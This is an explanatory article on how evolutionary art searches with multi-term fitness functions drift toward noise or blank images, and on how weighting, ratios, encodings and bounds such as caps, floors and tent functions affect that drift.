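# Preventing degenerate solutions in evolutionary search with multi-term fitness functions

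## What is a multi-term fitness function, and what counts as a degenerate solution?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that improve a set of candidate solutions over many rounds by keeping the better ones and copying them with random changes. Engineers use it for design and scheduling problems, and artists and programmers have used it to make pictures since the 1980s. It usually ranks candidates with a fitness function, a formula that gives each one a score. A multi-term fitness function combines several measures, or terms, into that score. For example, a formula for pictures might add a term for complexity to a term for colour. A degenerate solution is a candidate that scores highly but is trivial or worthless to the person who wrote the formula.

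### The evolutionary loop

A run starts with an initial population of candidates, which the program usually generates at random. The program scores every candidate with the fitness function and then selects parents, favouring high scores. It makes offspring from the parents by crossover, which joins parts of two parents, and by mutation, which introduces a random change. The offspring, sometimes together with the best of the older candidates, form the next generation, and the program repeats the cycle. The run ends after a set number of generations or when another stopping condition holds.

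Machado, Correia and Assunção (2017), in *Graph-Based Evolutionary Art*, ran this loop on drawings, with a population of 100 over 100 generations. They chose each parent by tournament selection, drawing ten candidates at random and taking the one with the highest score. Crossover had a probability of 0.6 and mutation a probability of 0.1. The top 2 per cent of each generation passed unchanged into the next (elitism), so the best score could never fall. Each run scored about 10,000 pictures, and they made thirty runs for each formula.

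*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) borrows the distinction between genotype and phenotype from biology. The genotype is the encoded description that crossover and mutation alter, and the phenotype is the output that the program produces from it, here an image. Selection acts on the phenotype, so a fitness function that measures only the finished image takes no account of how the genotype produced it.

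### How a genotype becomes an image

The most literal encoding is a list of pixel values, in which a mutation changes the colour of single pixels. Even a small greyscale picture of 128 by 128 pixels needs 16,384 numbers.

Most evolutionary art systems have followed Sims and used mathematical expressions instead. The genotype is a formula in the coordinates x and y, which the program evaluates at every pixel to get that pixel's colour. Sims built his expressions from functions such as arithmetic, sines and cosines, blurs and noise generators. A mutation might replace the absolute value of x with the cosine of x and change the whole image. If the function set includes an if-then-else operation, such a system can in principle draw anything, because an expression can divide the canvas into regions as small as single pixels and give each one a constant colour. *Breaking the Mould* (Correia, Machado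 and colleagues, 2020) recounts this proof. In practice the images tend to look abstract and mathematical. Worthless images are also very easy to write, since a single constant produces a uniform canvas and one call to a noise generator from Sims's function set fills the canvas with noise.

A compositional pattern-producing network works similarly, but with a small neural network in place of the formula. Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum (2018), in *Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations*, describe it as a network of arbitrary layout whose units apply functions chosen because they help create interesting patterns. The program queries the network at each point on a grid of coordinates and paints the output. The developers of Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed such images, explain that the networks in an earlier program of this type grew as they evolved, so a user could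 refine a rough shape into a face or a spaceship.

Machado and colleagues used a drawing grammar, in which the genotype is a set of rules. A rule might draw a square, then shrink and turn the frame and apply itself again. A program called Context Free renders the result from squares, circles and triangles. Grammars give clear shapes and lines, which expression-based images usually lack. They also make repeated rotation easy to write, and circular patterns turned up under several quite different fitness functions. The encoding thus affects which of many high-scoring pictures a search is likely to reach.

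### From human selectors to formulas

Sims had no fitness formula for his images. His program displayed a grid of pictures, and the user picked which ones to breed. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2002) surveyed the field that grew out of this practice, which he defined as evolutionary computation that optimises a system using subjective human evaluation. Its main weakness is that people are slow and get tired, which keeps populations small. Sims worked with 20 to 40 images at a time and one or two parents per generation, whereas he gave the usual population size for automatic search as 100 to 1,000 or more. A person could not realistically evaluate the 10,000 pictures from a single run by Machado and colleagues, let alone thirty such runs.

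Researchers began trying to automate the choice early. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks on a user's preferences and used them to guide the search. Other designers wrote formulas for visual qualities they considered desirable. Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution & Foundation*, still describe step-by-step manual selection as tedious. They gave the task to Gemini, Google's multimodal AI model, which made 1,600 pairwise choices in a 200-generation run.

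An automated formula covers only what its designer thought to include, whereas a person looking at a grid of pictures can reject one for a reason nobody had thought of before seeing it. Sims also observed that a search guided by human judgement has no single global optimum, since many different results may be interesting. A fixed formula ranks every possible picture, and the picture or group of pictures ranked highest may not be one that anyone would want to look at.

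No single measure has so far captured what people like, and according to *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, researchers generally agree that a universally valid aesthetic criterion cannot be found. Machado and colleagues ran searches that each used a single measure as fitness, and the resulting images show some of what such measures miss. Using the size of the compressed image file tended to produce colourful circular patterns with harsh contrasts. Counting contrasting colours produced very colourful pictures, most of them shapeless and random-looking. A more elaborate complexity measure produced well-structured images but eliminated colour, because it first converts each picture to greyscale.

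The natural response is to combine measures, in the hope that one will capture what another misses. *Incorporating characteristics of human creativity into an evolutionary art algorithm* (2010), for example, describes a search for portraits of Darwin with a fitness function that combined likeness to the sitter with rules of abstract painting, which at times conflicted with the likeness. A new term adds less the more it overlaps with the existing ones. In experiments by Machado and colleagues, maximising file size also raised the number of contrasting colours and the complexity score, so those terms partly duplicate one another. It did not bring the distribution of colour gradients closer to the bell curve that another of their measures used as its target.

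### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine terms is to multiply each by a fixed number and add up the results:

F(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here x is a candidate, each f is a term and each w is that term's weight. A negative weight turns a term into a penalty.

A weight sets the rate at which one term can be exchanged for another, though people often read it as a statement of importance. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, a picture that loses one unit of the first term keeps the same score by gaining two units of the second. This rate stays the same however much of each quality the picture already has. Suppose both weights are 1, the first term measures structure and the second measures colour. A picture with 6 units of each scores 12, while a picture with no structure and 13 units of colour scores 13. The second picture wins because the sum doesn't require a candidate to have some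 of each quality, even though the designer included the structure term because structure mattered.

When selection goes by rank, as in a tournament, only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all the weights doesn't change the order of the candidates. Equal weights are therefore still a choice about how to trade one term against another. Den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing Aesthetic Measures for Evolutionary Art*, combined three aesthetic measures with every weight set to 1. The trade-off this creates depends entirely on the units of the terms. Machado and colleagues plotted their file-size fitness on a scale running to 25,000, while their bell-curve measure cannot exceed 1. If someone added those two with equal weights, a perfect bell-curve score would count as much as one unit of file size and would have almost no effect on selection. Machado and colleagues did not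 add them; they multiplied logarithms of the terms. Designers commonly rescale terms to a shared range before adding them, but the choice of range then determines the trade-off.

When a fitness function has many terms, it becomes hard to tell which ones are influencing the results. *Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement* (2024) starts from this problem, which arises as designers add fitness functions to cover more aspects of artistic quality.

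### Proxies and degenerate solutions

Every term in these formulas is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Some proxies match the designer's preferences fairly well. In *Creative Discovery using QD Search* (2023), the designer of a drawing system ranked 255 of its images by preference, and the researchers compared the ranking with 14 image metrics. The best match was structural complexity, estimated from how much an image file shrinks under compression after some filtering. It correlated with the designer's ranking at r = 0.72, and the paper calls it a "reasonable proxy".

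A correlation of 0.72 leaves roughly half of the variation in the ranking unexplained. It was also measured on pictures with randomly generated genotypes, and a search that maximises the measure will move towards pictures unlike any of the 255. The correlation may not hold for those pictures. Goodhart's law is the observation that such correlations often fail when a search maximises the measure. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which an automatic aesthetic score rose over the generations, but people preferred the results to random images only 49 per cent of the time.

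A degenerate solution is the extreme case, where the proxy is high but the quality it was meant to measure is absent. The bell-curve measure, for example, scores an image by how closely its colour gradients follow a normal distribution, a pattern observed in many works of fine art. When Machado and colleagues used the measure in its original form, the search produced simplistic monochrome images, typically a single black square on a white background, because the gradients of an image with so few colours fit the curve trivially. Their fractal-dimension term failed in a similar way. It scored images by how close their estimated dimension was to 1.3, and the search easily found simple, non-fractal drawings for which an estimate near 1.3 was meaningless. In image evolution generally, the two usual degenerate outcomes are noise and blank or nearly blank pictures.

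Whether a solution is degenerate depends on the purpose of the search. An artist who wanted minimal compositions might be pleased with the black square, even though its score would be the same. Judging whether a candidate is degenerate therefore requires looking at it and knowing what the search was for, as well as knowing its fitness value.

### Faults that look similar

A worthless result can have other causes, which need different remedies. One is premature convergence, in which the search settles on a candidate even though higher-scoring ones exist. Banarse and colleagues worked with only 16 forms at a time under strong selection, and they warn that such a population can get stuck. In runs aimed at a centric diatom, a round microscopic organism with a delicate glass-like shell, the forms often stalled as spiky balls resembling sea urchins. One lineage stayed at this stage until about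 generation 91 and then developed a diatom's porous honeycomb surface, according to Gemini's summary of the run. The search in that run had therefore stalled before reaching a form the selector preferred. In other runs the cause is less certain. Gemini kept choosing spiky forms because they passed for "cellular detail", which sounds more like a defect in the selector than a search that stopped too soon. The system compares forms in pairs and has no overall score, so we can't settle the question by checking which form would score highest.

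A population loses diversity when all its candidates become alike. *Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement* reports this for runs with fewer fitness functions, where particular drawing techniques spread through the population and the outputs became very similar. Loss of diversity often leads to premature convergence, because crossover between near-identical parents produces little that is new. It can occur without degenerate solutions, for example when a population consists of a hundred copies of an excellent picture. A hundred different patches of noise would be degenerate despite their diversity. In the colour-counting runs of Machado and colleagues, most of thirty independent populations ended in shapeless images, and loss of diversity inside one population cannot explain why separate populations ended the same way.

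A software bug is easier to rule out, because an independent calculation of the score will expose any difference between what the program computes and the formula on paper. The black square passes that test, since its gradients do fit the curve. Context Free's automatic zoom is a borderline case. The program zooms in on whatever a grammar draws and crops the empty canvas, so a figure rotated about a fixed point fills the frame, leaves more room for abrupt colour changes and yields a larger file. The software works as intended, and the file-size measure favours drawings that benefit from the zoom. By contrast, Machado and colleagues had to alter the program's source code because its limit on drawn shapes let grammars that draw nothing loop forever.

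Mistaking a degenerate solution for premature convergence does the most harm in practice, because the standard cures for premature convergence are a larger population, more mutation and longer runs. These help when better-scoring candidates are also better pictures. But a degenerate solution may be the true optimum of the formula. Any improvement to the search then makes it more likely to appear, and under elitism only a candidate with an equal or higher score can displace it. A weak search may even hide the defect by stopping at a decent picture before it reaches the optimum. Machado and colleagues got rid of the black squares by putting a lower limit on the spread of the gradients in the formula, and colourful images appeared. Other degenerate solutions are local peaks that happen to be easy to reach, and a stronger search may get past them. A longer run helps to tell the cases apart. If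 the pictures improve as the scores rise, the search was at fault, and if they get worse, the fault is in the formula.

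## Why does the search end in noise or a blank image?

Noise and blank images are the extremes of the simplest measures used in fitness functions, and when designers add these measures together, one of the extremes often still scores highest. The problem can get worse if one term outweighs the others or the formula divides by a number close to zero. The encoding also matters, because a search usually first finds the images that are easiest to encode.

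### Order, complexity and the space between them

Many of the terms in use descend from a formula that the mathematician George David Birkhoff published in 1933:

M = O / C

In Birkhoff's formula, M = O/C, M is an object's aesthetic measure, O is its order (the regularity and repetition of its elements) and C is its complexity (roughly the number of elements). A simple, regular figure therefore scores best. Johnson, McCormack and colleagues (2019) review later tests of this idea in *Understanding Aesthetics and Fitness Measures in Evolutionary Art Systems* and note that Birkhoff ran no experiments to validate it. The psychologist Hans Eysenck asked 11,000 people to sort Birkhoff's polygons by preference and concluded that complexity adds to beauty, as order does. Eysenck's formula therefore rewards complexity instead of penalising it as Birkhoff's does.

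The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like moderate complexity best, so that liking plotted against complexity forms an inverted U. Some experiments since then have found this curve, while others have found that liking simply rises with complexity. Güçlütürk and colleagues (2016), whose study Johnson and colleagues describe, had 30 people rate 144 computer-generated greyscale images. The average ratings formed an inverted U, but this came from combining a group whose liking fell with complexity and a group whose liking rose. Many viewers may therefore not like moderate complexity best, even though the average ratings peak there.

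A term that rises steadily with complexity is highest at the disordered end of the scale, and a term that rises steadily with order is highest at the ordered end. Designers who add the two hope that the combined score will peak somewhere in between, where preference may also peak.

### Where the common measures peak

Entropy is a popular stand-in for complexity. For a greyscale image with 256 possible grey levels, a program counts how often each level occurs and computes

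H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. A blank canvas has only one level, so H is 0. The maximum is 8 bits, which an image reaches when all 256 levels are equally common. Uniform noise, in which the program draws each pixel at random from the 256 levels, gets almost all the way there: a noisy image of 128 by 128 pixels averages about 7.99.

This kind of entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves H unchanged, and a smooth ramp from black to white can score 8, just as noise does. Compressed file size does depend on arrangement, because a compression program shortens a file by exploiting repetition and predictability. A smooth ramp shrinks to very little and an all-black image to almost nothing, while random pixels barely shrink. So noise is at or near the maximum for both measures.

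Designers still have a good reason to use file size, because it tracks people's judgements of complexity on ordinary pictures. Johnson and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 from Donderi and McFadden (2005). Forsythe and colleagues (2011) found correlations ranging from 0.74 for decorative figurative images down to 0.42 for abstract art. Their 800 test images were artworks, decorative images and photographs, so the result is weak evidence about noise. It also concerns only complexity, and people don't necessarily like complex pictures.

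Measures of order have the opposite problem. *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness* (den Heijer, 2012) measures left-right symmetry by comparing each pixel with the one opposite it across the central axis. The score is the share of pairs whose brightness differs by less than 5 per cent of the full range. A blank canvas scores a perfect 1, and it would also get the top score on any measure that rewards compressibility. Den Heijer expected that symmetry alone would produce monotonous, perhaps single-coloured images, since these are easy to evolve and highly symmetrical, so he multiplied symmetry by an entropy term that he called liveliness. His expectation is sensible, but he ran no search on symmetry alone to confirm it.

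A blank image can also score highest on a measure where nobody expected it to. In *Automated Evolution of Interesting Images*, Auerbach (2012) evolved images using pattern-producing networks and scored each one by the number of results it returned in Google's search by image. He reasoned that pictures people find interesting are likely to be on the web. The runs tended to converge on a single flat colour, which differed between runs. Auerbach suspected that a flat colour matches every picture containing that colour, but he could not check because Google's system is proprietary.

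### Four images and two terms

This example scores greyscale images on two terms, the entropy H and a symmetry score S. S is 1 minus the average brightness difference between opposite pixels, measured as a fraction of the full range. Two random grey levels differ by about a third of the range on average, so uniform noise has an S of about 0.665. Mirrored noise has noise on the left half and its exact reflection on the right. The values for the ordinary picture are invented.

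| Image | H | S | H + S | H/8 + S | H/8 + 3S | H/8 + 4S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Uniform noise | 8 | 0.665 | 8.67 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 3.66 |
| Mirrored noise | 8 | 1 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary picture | 6 | 0.8 | 6.80 | 1.55 | 3.15 | 3.95 |

Under the plain sum H + S, noise scores higher than the picture, 8.67 to 6.80. Entropy can vary by 8 bits and symmetry by only 1, so going from no symmetry to perfect symmetry raises the score only as much as adding one bit of entropy.

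One term also dominated the equally weighted sum of three measures that den Heijer and Eiben used. The resulting images resembled those from the bell-curve measure alone, and the researchers attributed this to its higher average fitness, about 0.5 against about 0.2 for each of the other two. But a high average cannot influence a ranking by itself, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the order unchanged. A term influences selection through the differences between candidates' scores, and the bell-curve scores also varied most. Among the fittest images from the combined runs, they had a standard deviation of 0.337, compared with 0.031 for a complexity measure. The fractal-dimension scores were all zero, so nearly all the variation in total fitness among these images came from the bell-curve term.

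Oddly, images evolved for the combined measure had a lower reported average on it (0.081) than images evolved for the bell-curve measure alone (0.199). The combined search was evidently still far from its optimum after ten generations. Its images show which term was guiding the search, but not which image the formula ranks highest.

Den Heijer and Eiben suggested normalising the terms, but this works less well when a term has a long tail, with a few rare candidates scoring far above the rest. Suppose that scores on two terms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one candidate in a thousand reaches 20 on the second term. Dividing each term by its standard deviation gives that candidate a score of about 29 on the second term, while the best possible score on the first is about 3.5. The outlier still wins every tournament it enters, however poor its first score is, and its offspring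 can soon take over the population.

In the four-image example neither term has a long tail, so dividing H by 8 does put the two on an equal footing. With a weight w on symmetry, the formula becomes H/8 + wS. The picture then beats plain noise if

0.75 + 0.8w > 1 + 0.665w

which requires w to be above about 1.85. It beats the blank if

0.75 + 0.8w > w

which requires w to be below 3.75. There is thus a band of weights in which the picture beats both of the usual degenerate solutions, and a designer who tested only those two might think the problem solved. The band depends on the invented values. If the picture's symmetry were 0.74 instead of 0.8, it would need a weight above 3.33 to beat noise and below 2.88 to beat the blank, and no weight could do both.

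Mirrored noise has the highest possible value on both terms, so it ranks first at every positive weight and under any other formula that rises with each term, including their product. A stricter symmetry measure doesn't help. On the pair-counting measure that den Heijer used, plain noise would score only about 0.1, because few random pairs match closely, but mirrored noise would still score 1. Since rescaling and reweighting can't fix this formula, the designer has to either stop rewarding the highest values of a term or add a term that distinguishes noise from structure.

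A plain gradient from black at the top edge to white at the bottom gets the same top score of 9 as mirrored noise, because it uses every grey level equally and is its own mirror image. It is also about the simplest image an expression-based system can produce, because its whole genotype can be the symbol y.

### Dividing by a number close to zero

Birkhoff illustrated his ratio of order to complexity with polygons, which have at least three sides, so their complexity never comes close to zero. In a search over images, it can. If symmetry measures order and entropy measures complexity, an ordinary picture with a symmetry of 0.8 and an entropy of 6 bits scores about 0.13, while a blank canvas scores 1/0, which is undefined. A black canvas of 128 by 128 pixels with one white pixel has almost perfect symmetry and an entropy of about 0.00094 bits, so it scores more than 1,000. Adding a small constant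 to the denominator prevents division by zero, but nearly blank images still score highest unless the constant is fairly large.

A later family of measures, which began with Machado and Cardoso in 1998, puts complexity in the numerator:

M = IC / PC

IC is image complexity, and PC is processing complexity, the effort needed to take in the image. The idea is that people enjoy images that look rich but are easy to process, such as fractals. Machado and colleagues estimated both quantities with lossy compression, which discards some detail to save space. For each, they multiplied the compression error by the compressed size as a fraction of the original, using JPEG for IC and fractal compression for PC. A blank grey canvas should compress without any error under both schemes, which makes the ratio 0/0. A nearly blank image makes both values tiny, so quirks of the compression programs can determine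 the result.

The ratio also rewards images that are harder to compress with JPEG than with fractal compression. Abrupt changes from black to white have this effect, raising IC more than PC. In the runs by Machado and colleagues, this helped to push the search towards stark, high-contrast images. They had already limited each component of the formula because earlier work had shown them that evolution could exploit weaknesses in the estimates.

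Machado and Cardoso's measure had looked promising for judging existing designs. Johnson and colleagues report that it scored up to 66 out of 90, better than fine-art graduates had done, on a test of choosing which of two or three similar designs follows certain aesthetic principles. But an evolutionary search changes designs to raise their score, which doesn't happen in the test.

Some ratios take PC from the genotype instead of the image. In the version used in *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, the numerator is the image's compressed size divided by its original size, and the denominator is the same fraction for the expression that generates the image. According to the paper, the measure can in theory reach infinity if the image cannot be compressed and the expression compresses to the minimum. A long, repetitive expression built around a noise generator would come close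 to this, because the noise cannot be compressed and the expression compresses to almost nothing.

*Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (Ekárt, Joó and colleagues, 2012) tabulates another such ratio, entropy divided by the length of the compressed expression, for the 16 basic patterns in its system. The four plain coordinates and the noise generator scored between 7.00 and 7.88. The other eleven patterns, which have longer formulas, scored between 0.85 and 3.93. One of the coordinates is a ramp from one side of the canvas to the other, and its score of 7.64 is probably due more to its one-symbol formula than to anything visible in the image.

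A ratio need not ruin a search, however. In *Evolution of aesthetically pleasing images without human-in-the-loop*, Atkins, Klapaukh and colleagues (2010) ran searches on four ratios of image complexity to processing complexity. The numerator was entropy or JPEG compression, and the denominator was fractal compression or run-length encoding, which shortens runs of identical pixels. A survey of 100 people showed that each ratio could produce pleasing images, but it did not show which images each ratio ranks highest.

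### What the encoding makes easy

Ekárt and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the role of the encoding. In their study, 137 people used an evolutionary art program over 498 sessions. In each generation, a user picked two of 16 greyscale images as parents. After at least 25 generations, the program calculated which two of four aesthetic measures best fitted that user's choices. It then ran 16 generations on its own, preferring images that no other image beat on those two measures, and the user rated the result.

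Very few users were satisfied, and the researchers found that one building block was largely responsible, a variable called g that fills the canvas with random noise. It appeared in only 40 of the images that users had evolved and submitted as their best, but occurred 320 times in the automatically evolved ones. It dominated 64.5 per cent of the automatic images that users disliked. On the image-to-expression compression ratio, g scored 0.59, while 13 of the 16 basic patterns scored 0.13 or less. It also came first on the bell-curve measure and tied for first on a measure that compares the entropy of an image's four quarters with that of the whole.

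Users appeared to follow their best pair of measures in more than 79 per cent of selection steps, but the program compared newly chosen images only with previous choices, not with the images users rejected. A user could therefore reject every noisy image on the screen and still be counted as following the measures.

The team then removed g, the noise generator, and ran a smaller experiment of 24 sessions with the same measures. Eight users liked the automatic result at least somewhat, ten were neutral and six disliked it. The sample is small, but the improvement is good evidence that easy access to noise had caused much of the failure. Two thirds of the users were still neutral or negative, so the measures remained poor guides even without g.

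Other encodings make noise harder to reach. When Auerbach selected for the largest compressed file, his pattern-producing networks gave images that reminded him of concert posters from the 1960s. The drawing grammars of Machado and colleagues gave circular patterns under a similar measure. Noise would have made a larger file in both cases, but these encodings build images from smooth functions or repeated shapes, which makes unrelated neighbouring pixels difficult to produce. The two systems differ from that of Ekárt and colleagues in many other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive. With a plain list of pixel values, by contrast, the random starting population consists entirely of noise, so a search for high entropy begins almost at the maximum.

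How easily a search can reach an image can determine what it produces, even when the image is not worthless. Den Heijer tried to evolve pictures whose two halves had similar colours and brightness without being mirror images, but many came out symmetrical anyway. A symmetrical picture automatically satisfies the balance measure, and he suspected that symmetry was easier for his system to produce than balance without it. He also never reported mirrored noise, although it would have earned the top score when fitness was the product of symmetry and entropy. The images he selected as representative were varied patterns, which suggests that his searches stopped well short of the formula's optimum. Adding a function to the encoding could make mirrored noise easier to reach, and the pictures might then get worse even though the fitness function had not changed.

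## How do bounds on individual terms work, and what have they changed?

Mirrored noise ranked first in the four-image example because extremes score highest on both terms. A bound limits how much a term can add to or subtract from fitness, so a designer can use one to reward complexity only up to the level of an ordinary picture. Bounds have eliminated some degenerate solutions in image evolution but not others, and a badly placed bound can leave the search with nothing to guide it.

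### The kinds of bound

The simplest bound is a cap, min(f, T), which equals the term f up to a limit T and stays at T beyond it. Two candidates above the limit tie on that term, so the other terms decide between them. In an earlier example, a picture with 6 units each of structure and colour scored 12 and lost to a picture with no structure and 13 units of colour. If the designer caps both terms at 8, the first picture still scores 12 but the second drops to 8. A cap doesn't penalise extremes, though, so noise still gets the full T points for complexity.

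A floor, max(f, L), limits a term from below. It matters most in a denominator, as in the earlier ratio of symmetry to entropy, where an almost blank canvas scored above 1,000 and an ordinary picture scored 0.13. If entropy has a floor of 6 bits, the picture's own value, the canvas's score drops to about 0.17. The canvas still beats the picture because the floor raises its entropy only to 6 bits, the same as the picture's, and it is more symmetric.

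An inverted tent, b + |x − b|, avoids this. It equals x when x is above b and 2b − x when x is below, so it is lowest at b and rises on both sides. With b set to 6, the almost blank canvas has a denominator of nearly 12 and scores 0.08, which is lower than the picture's 0.13.

A tent function does the corresponding job for a term that adds to fitness:

max(0, a − |f − a|)

The tent function rises linearly from zero to its peak at the target a, then falls back to zero at 2a. Because a sets the tent's height and width as well as its position, a designer who wants a narrower tent has to add another constant.

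A smoother way to reward a term's value f for being near a target t is a closeness score, 1/(1 + |t − f|). The score is 1 at the target and 0.5 one unit away, and it never reaches zero. Its strictness depends on the term's units. A file size that misses its target by 1,000 bytes scores about 0.001, while a fractal dimension of 1.6 scores 0.77 against a target of 1.3.

Saturating transforms shrink the reward for further gains without setting a target. The logarithm log(1 + f) keeps rising, but each further unit adds less, while a sigmoid such as 1/(1 + e^(−(f − m)/s)) levels off at 1, with m setting its midpoint and s its steepness. If a designer adds the logarithms of structure and colour, the shapeless picture needs more than 48 units of colour to beat the one with 6 of each, because (1 + 6) × (1 + 6) = 49. Under the plain sum, it needed more than 12. But a logarithm has no upper limit,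 so a candidate with an extreme enough score on one term can still win.

The table gives sample values, with the limits and targets all set to 6.

| Value of the term | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Floor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Tent | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| log(1 + f) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.56 | 3.04 |

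A designer can also reject every candidate whose value lies outside a chosen range. This removes the extremes but doesn't change the ranking of the candidates that remain. If fitness rises with complexity and the program rejects every image with a complexity above 10, the highest-scoring images will have a complexity just below 10.

### What a flat score costs

Selection compares scores, so it cannot improve a term in a region where every candidate scores the same on it. A tent with its target at 6 is zero for everything above 12. If a search starts from noisy images with values between 15 and 20, a slightly simpler image gains nothing. A closeness score would still rank the simpler image higher. The difference would be tiny, but tournament selection depends only on the order of the scores. A difference that small would matter much less under roulette-wheel selection, where a candidate's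 chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness.

Flat stretches can be useful when a fitness function has several terms. Once most of the population has reached the cap on complexity, differences in the other terms drive selection, which is usually what the designer intended. But if all the terms are flat at once, selection has no fitness differences to act on.

Crossover and mutation continue to change a population in such a region. In *All the Truth About NEvAr*, Machado and Cardoso (2002) report that when their image-evolving program, NEvAr, assigned fitness at random, the images became either blank or noisy, even when the first population was not random. A flat region may well have the same effect, since equal scores, like random ones, carry no information about the images. The paper reports this result in a single remark, without details of the runs. If it holds more widely,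 a bound that flattens too much of the score could bring back the images it was meant to exclude, because the encoding makes them easy to reach.

### From filters to targets

In the original version of NEvAr, the user chose the parents, and the first limits were filters that spared the user from looking at hopeless images. One filter discarded any image whose complexity, estimated from JPEG compression, fell outside a range that the user could adjust. Machado and Cardoso showed a typical starting population with limits of 1 and 10. They also listed the complexity of 16 images from the database in which users kept their useful results. Two of these measured 11.5 and 12.1, so an upper limit of 10 would have discarded images that users had chosen to keep.

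Another filter inspected the genotype to check that both coordinates, x and y, appeared in the expression, since an expression with neither produces a single flat colour and one with only x or only y produces stripes. It also checked the outermost function, because a noise generator there always produces noise. The filter was crude but needed little computation, since the program didn't have to draw the image first.

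For automatic runs, Machado and Cardoso used a formula based on their ratio of image complexity to processing complexity. In the slightly simplified version of 2005 it is

F = ICᵃ / ((PC₀ × PC₁)ᵇ × (PC₁ − PC₀)ᶜ)

IC is the JPEG estimate, and PC₀ and PC₁ are fractal-compression estimates at a coarser and a finer level of detail. The difference in the denominator favours images whose processing complexity changes little as detail is added. The 2002 version divided this difference by PC₁. The exponents a, b and c were 1, 0.4 and 0.2.

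The 2002 runs already had an upper limit on IC and lower limits on the quantities in the denominator. Machado and Cardoso chose the lower limits separately for each experiment and kept them fixed during it, with the filters switched off. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007) later expressed these limits as min and max functions and noted that evolutionary algorithms naturally tend to exploit the shortcomings of a fitness function. The images from the 2002 runs exceeded the researchers' expectations. However, the researchers compared the images with the results of random fitness rather than with runs of the same formula without limits, so the effect of the limits is unknown.

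*Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* (Machado, Cardoso and colleagues, 2005) replaced the caps and floors with tent functions, upright for the numerator and inverted for the two parts of the denominator. The stated reason was to give users more control. They could type in target values or have the program measure an image they liked, and they could change the targets at any time during a run.

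In the run they showed, the targets were 5 for image complexity and 0.1 for each part of the denominator. The user scored only populations 5, 11 and 17, and the formula scored the rest. From their own inspection of a few displayed populations, the researchers judged the 20th population clearly better than the third population of a fully interactive run, which had taken the same effort from the user, and comparable to that run's 20th. They also warned that the method worked only if the user intervened often enough, because the user's guidance kept the search from settling on local optima and took account of colour, which the formula ignored.

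### The complexity formula with limits

Machado and colleagues reused the tents in their drawing-grammar experiments. They set the targets to 6, 24 and 1.1 after measuring images that they found desirable. If P stands for PC₀ × PC₁ and D for PC₁ − PC₀, the bounded quantities are

IC′ = max(0, 6 − |IC − 6|)

P′ = 24 + |P − 24|

D′ = 1.1 + |D − 1.1|

The next table gives example values calculated with the exponents 1, 0.4 and 0.2 from the earlier papers. Three rows use measurements from the list of 16 database images, and the other two use invented numbers. The table only illustrates the arithmetic, because the compression settings may have changed between the papers and the later program might have scored those images differently.

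| Image | IC | P | D | Score without limits | Score with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly blank (invented) | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 15.8 | 0.002 |
| Simplest of the 16 | 2.40 | 7.51 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Medium complexity | 5.74 | 131.6 | 12.6 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most complex of the 16 | 12.1 | 2,307 | 65.7 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Exactly on target (invented) | 6 | 24 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

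Without limits, the nearly blank image scores far higher than all the others. Its complexity estimates are all tiny, but with these exponents the score depends only on the ratio between them, and its fractal estimates are roughly ten times smaller than its JPEG estimate. Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so being nearly blank doesn't lower it.

With the limits in place, the denominator cannot fall below about 3.63, so a tiny numerator gives a tiny score. A plain floor on the denominator would have achieved nearly the same here, because a blank canvas has almost zero JPEG complexity. A floor failed in the example of symmetry divided by entropy because a blank canvas has the highest possible symmetry. The inverted tents also penalize values below target, but with these exponents the penalty can reduce the score by at most about a third.

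The inverted tents don't change the denominator when values are above their targets. The medium image has a P of 131.6, well above 24, so its score stays the same. The target therefore determines how many images the bound affects. The 2005 targets of 0.1 would have left the denominators of all 16 database images unchanged and only protected against nearly blank images. A target of 24 considerably changes the score of the simplest image, even though a user had chosen to keep it.

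The numerator's tent penalizes complex images heavily. The most complex of the 16 images scores zero because its IC of 12.1 is just above the tent's upper limit of 12. The bounded formula also has a maximum of 1.65, which an image reaches only by meeting all three targets.

### Six measures under the same conditions

Machado and colleagues tested complexity and five other measures one at a time, and most of the six had some kind of bound.

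| Measure | Bound | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed file size | None | Colourful circular patterns |
| Contrasting colours | None added; the palette allows at most 256 | Very colourful, mostly shapeless images |
| Fractal dimension | Closeness to 1.3 | Mostly simple, non-fractal images |
| Lacunarity | Closeness to 0.90 | Mostly simple, non-fractal images |
| Complexity | Tent and two inverted tents | Structured images with few colours |
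| Colour gradients | Closeness to a perfect fit, with a floor on the spread | Structured variation in colour |

To count contrasting colours, the program reduced an image to 256 colours and sorted them by frequency. It then compared each colour with the next in the list, removed those that differed by less than 1 per cent of the greatest possible distance, and counted the rest. Lacunarity describes how unevenly the gaps in a shape are distributed.

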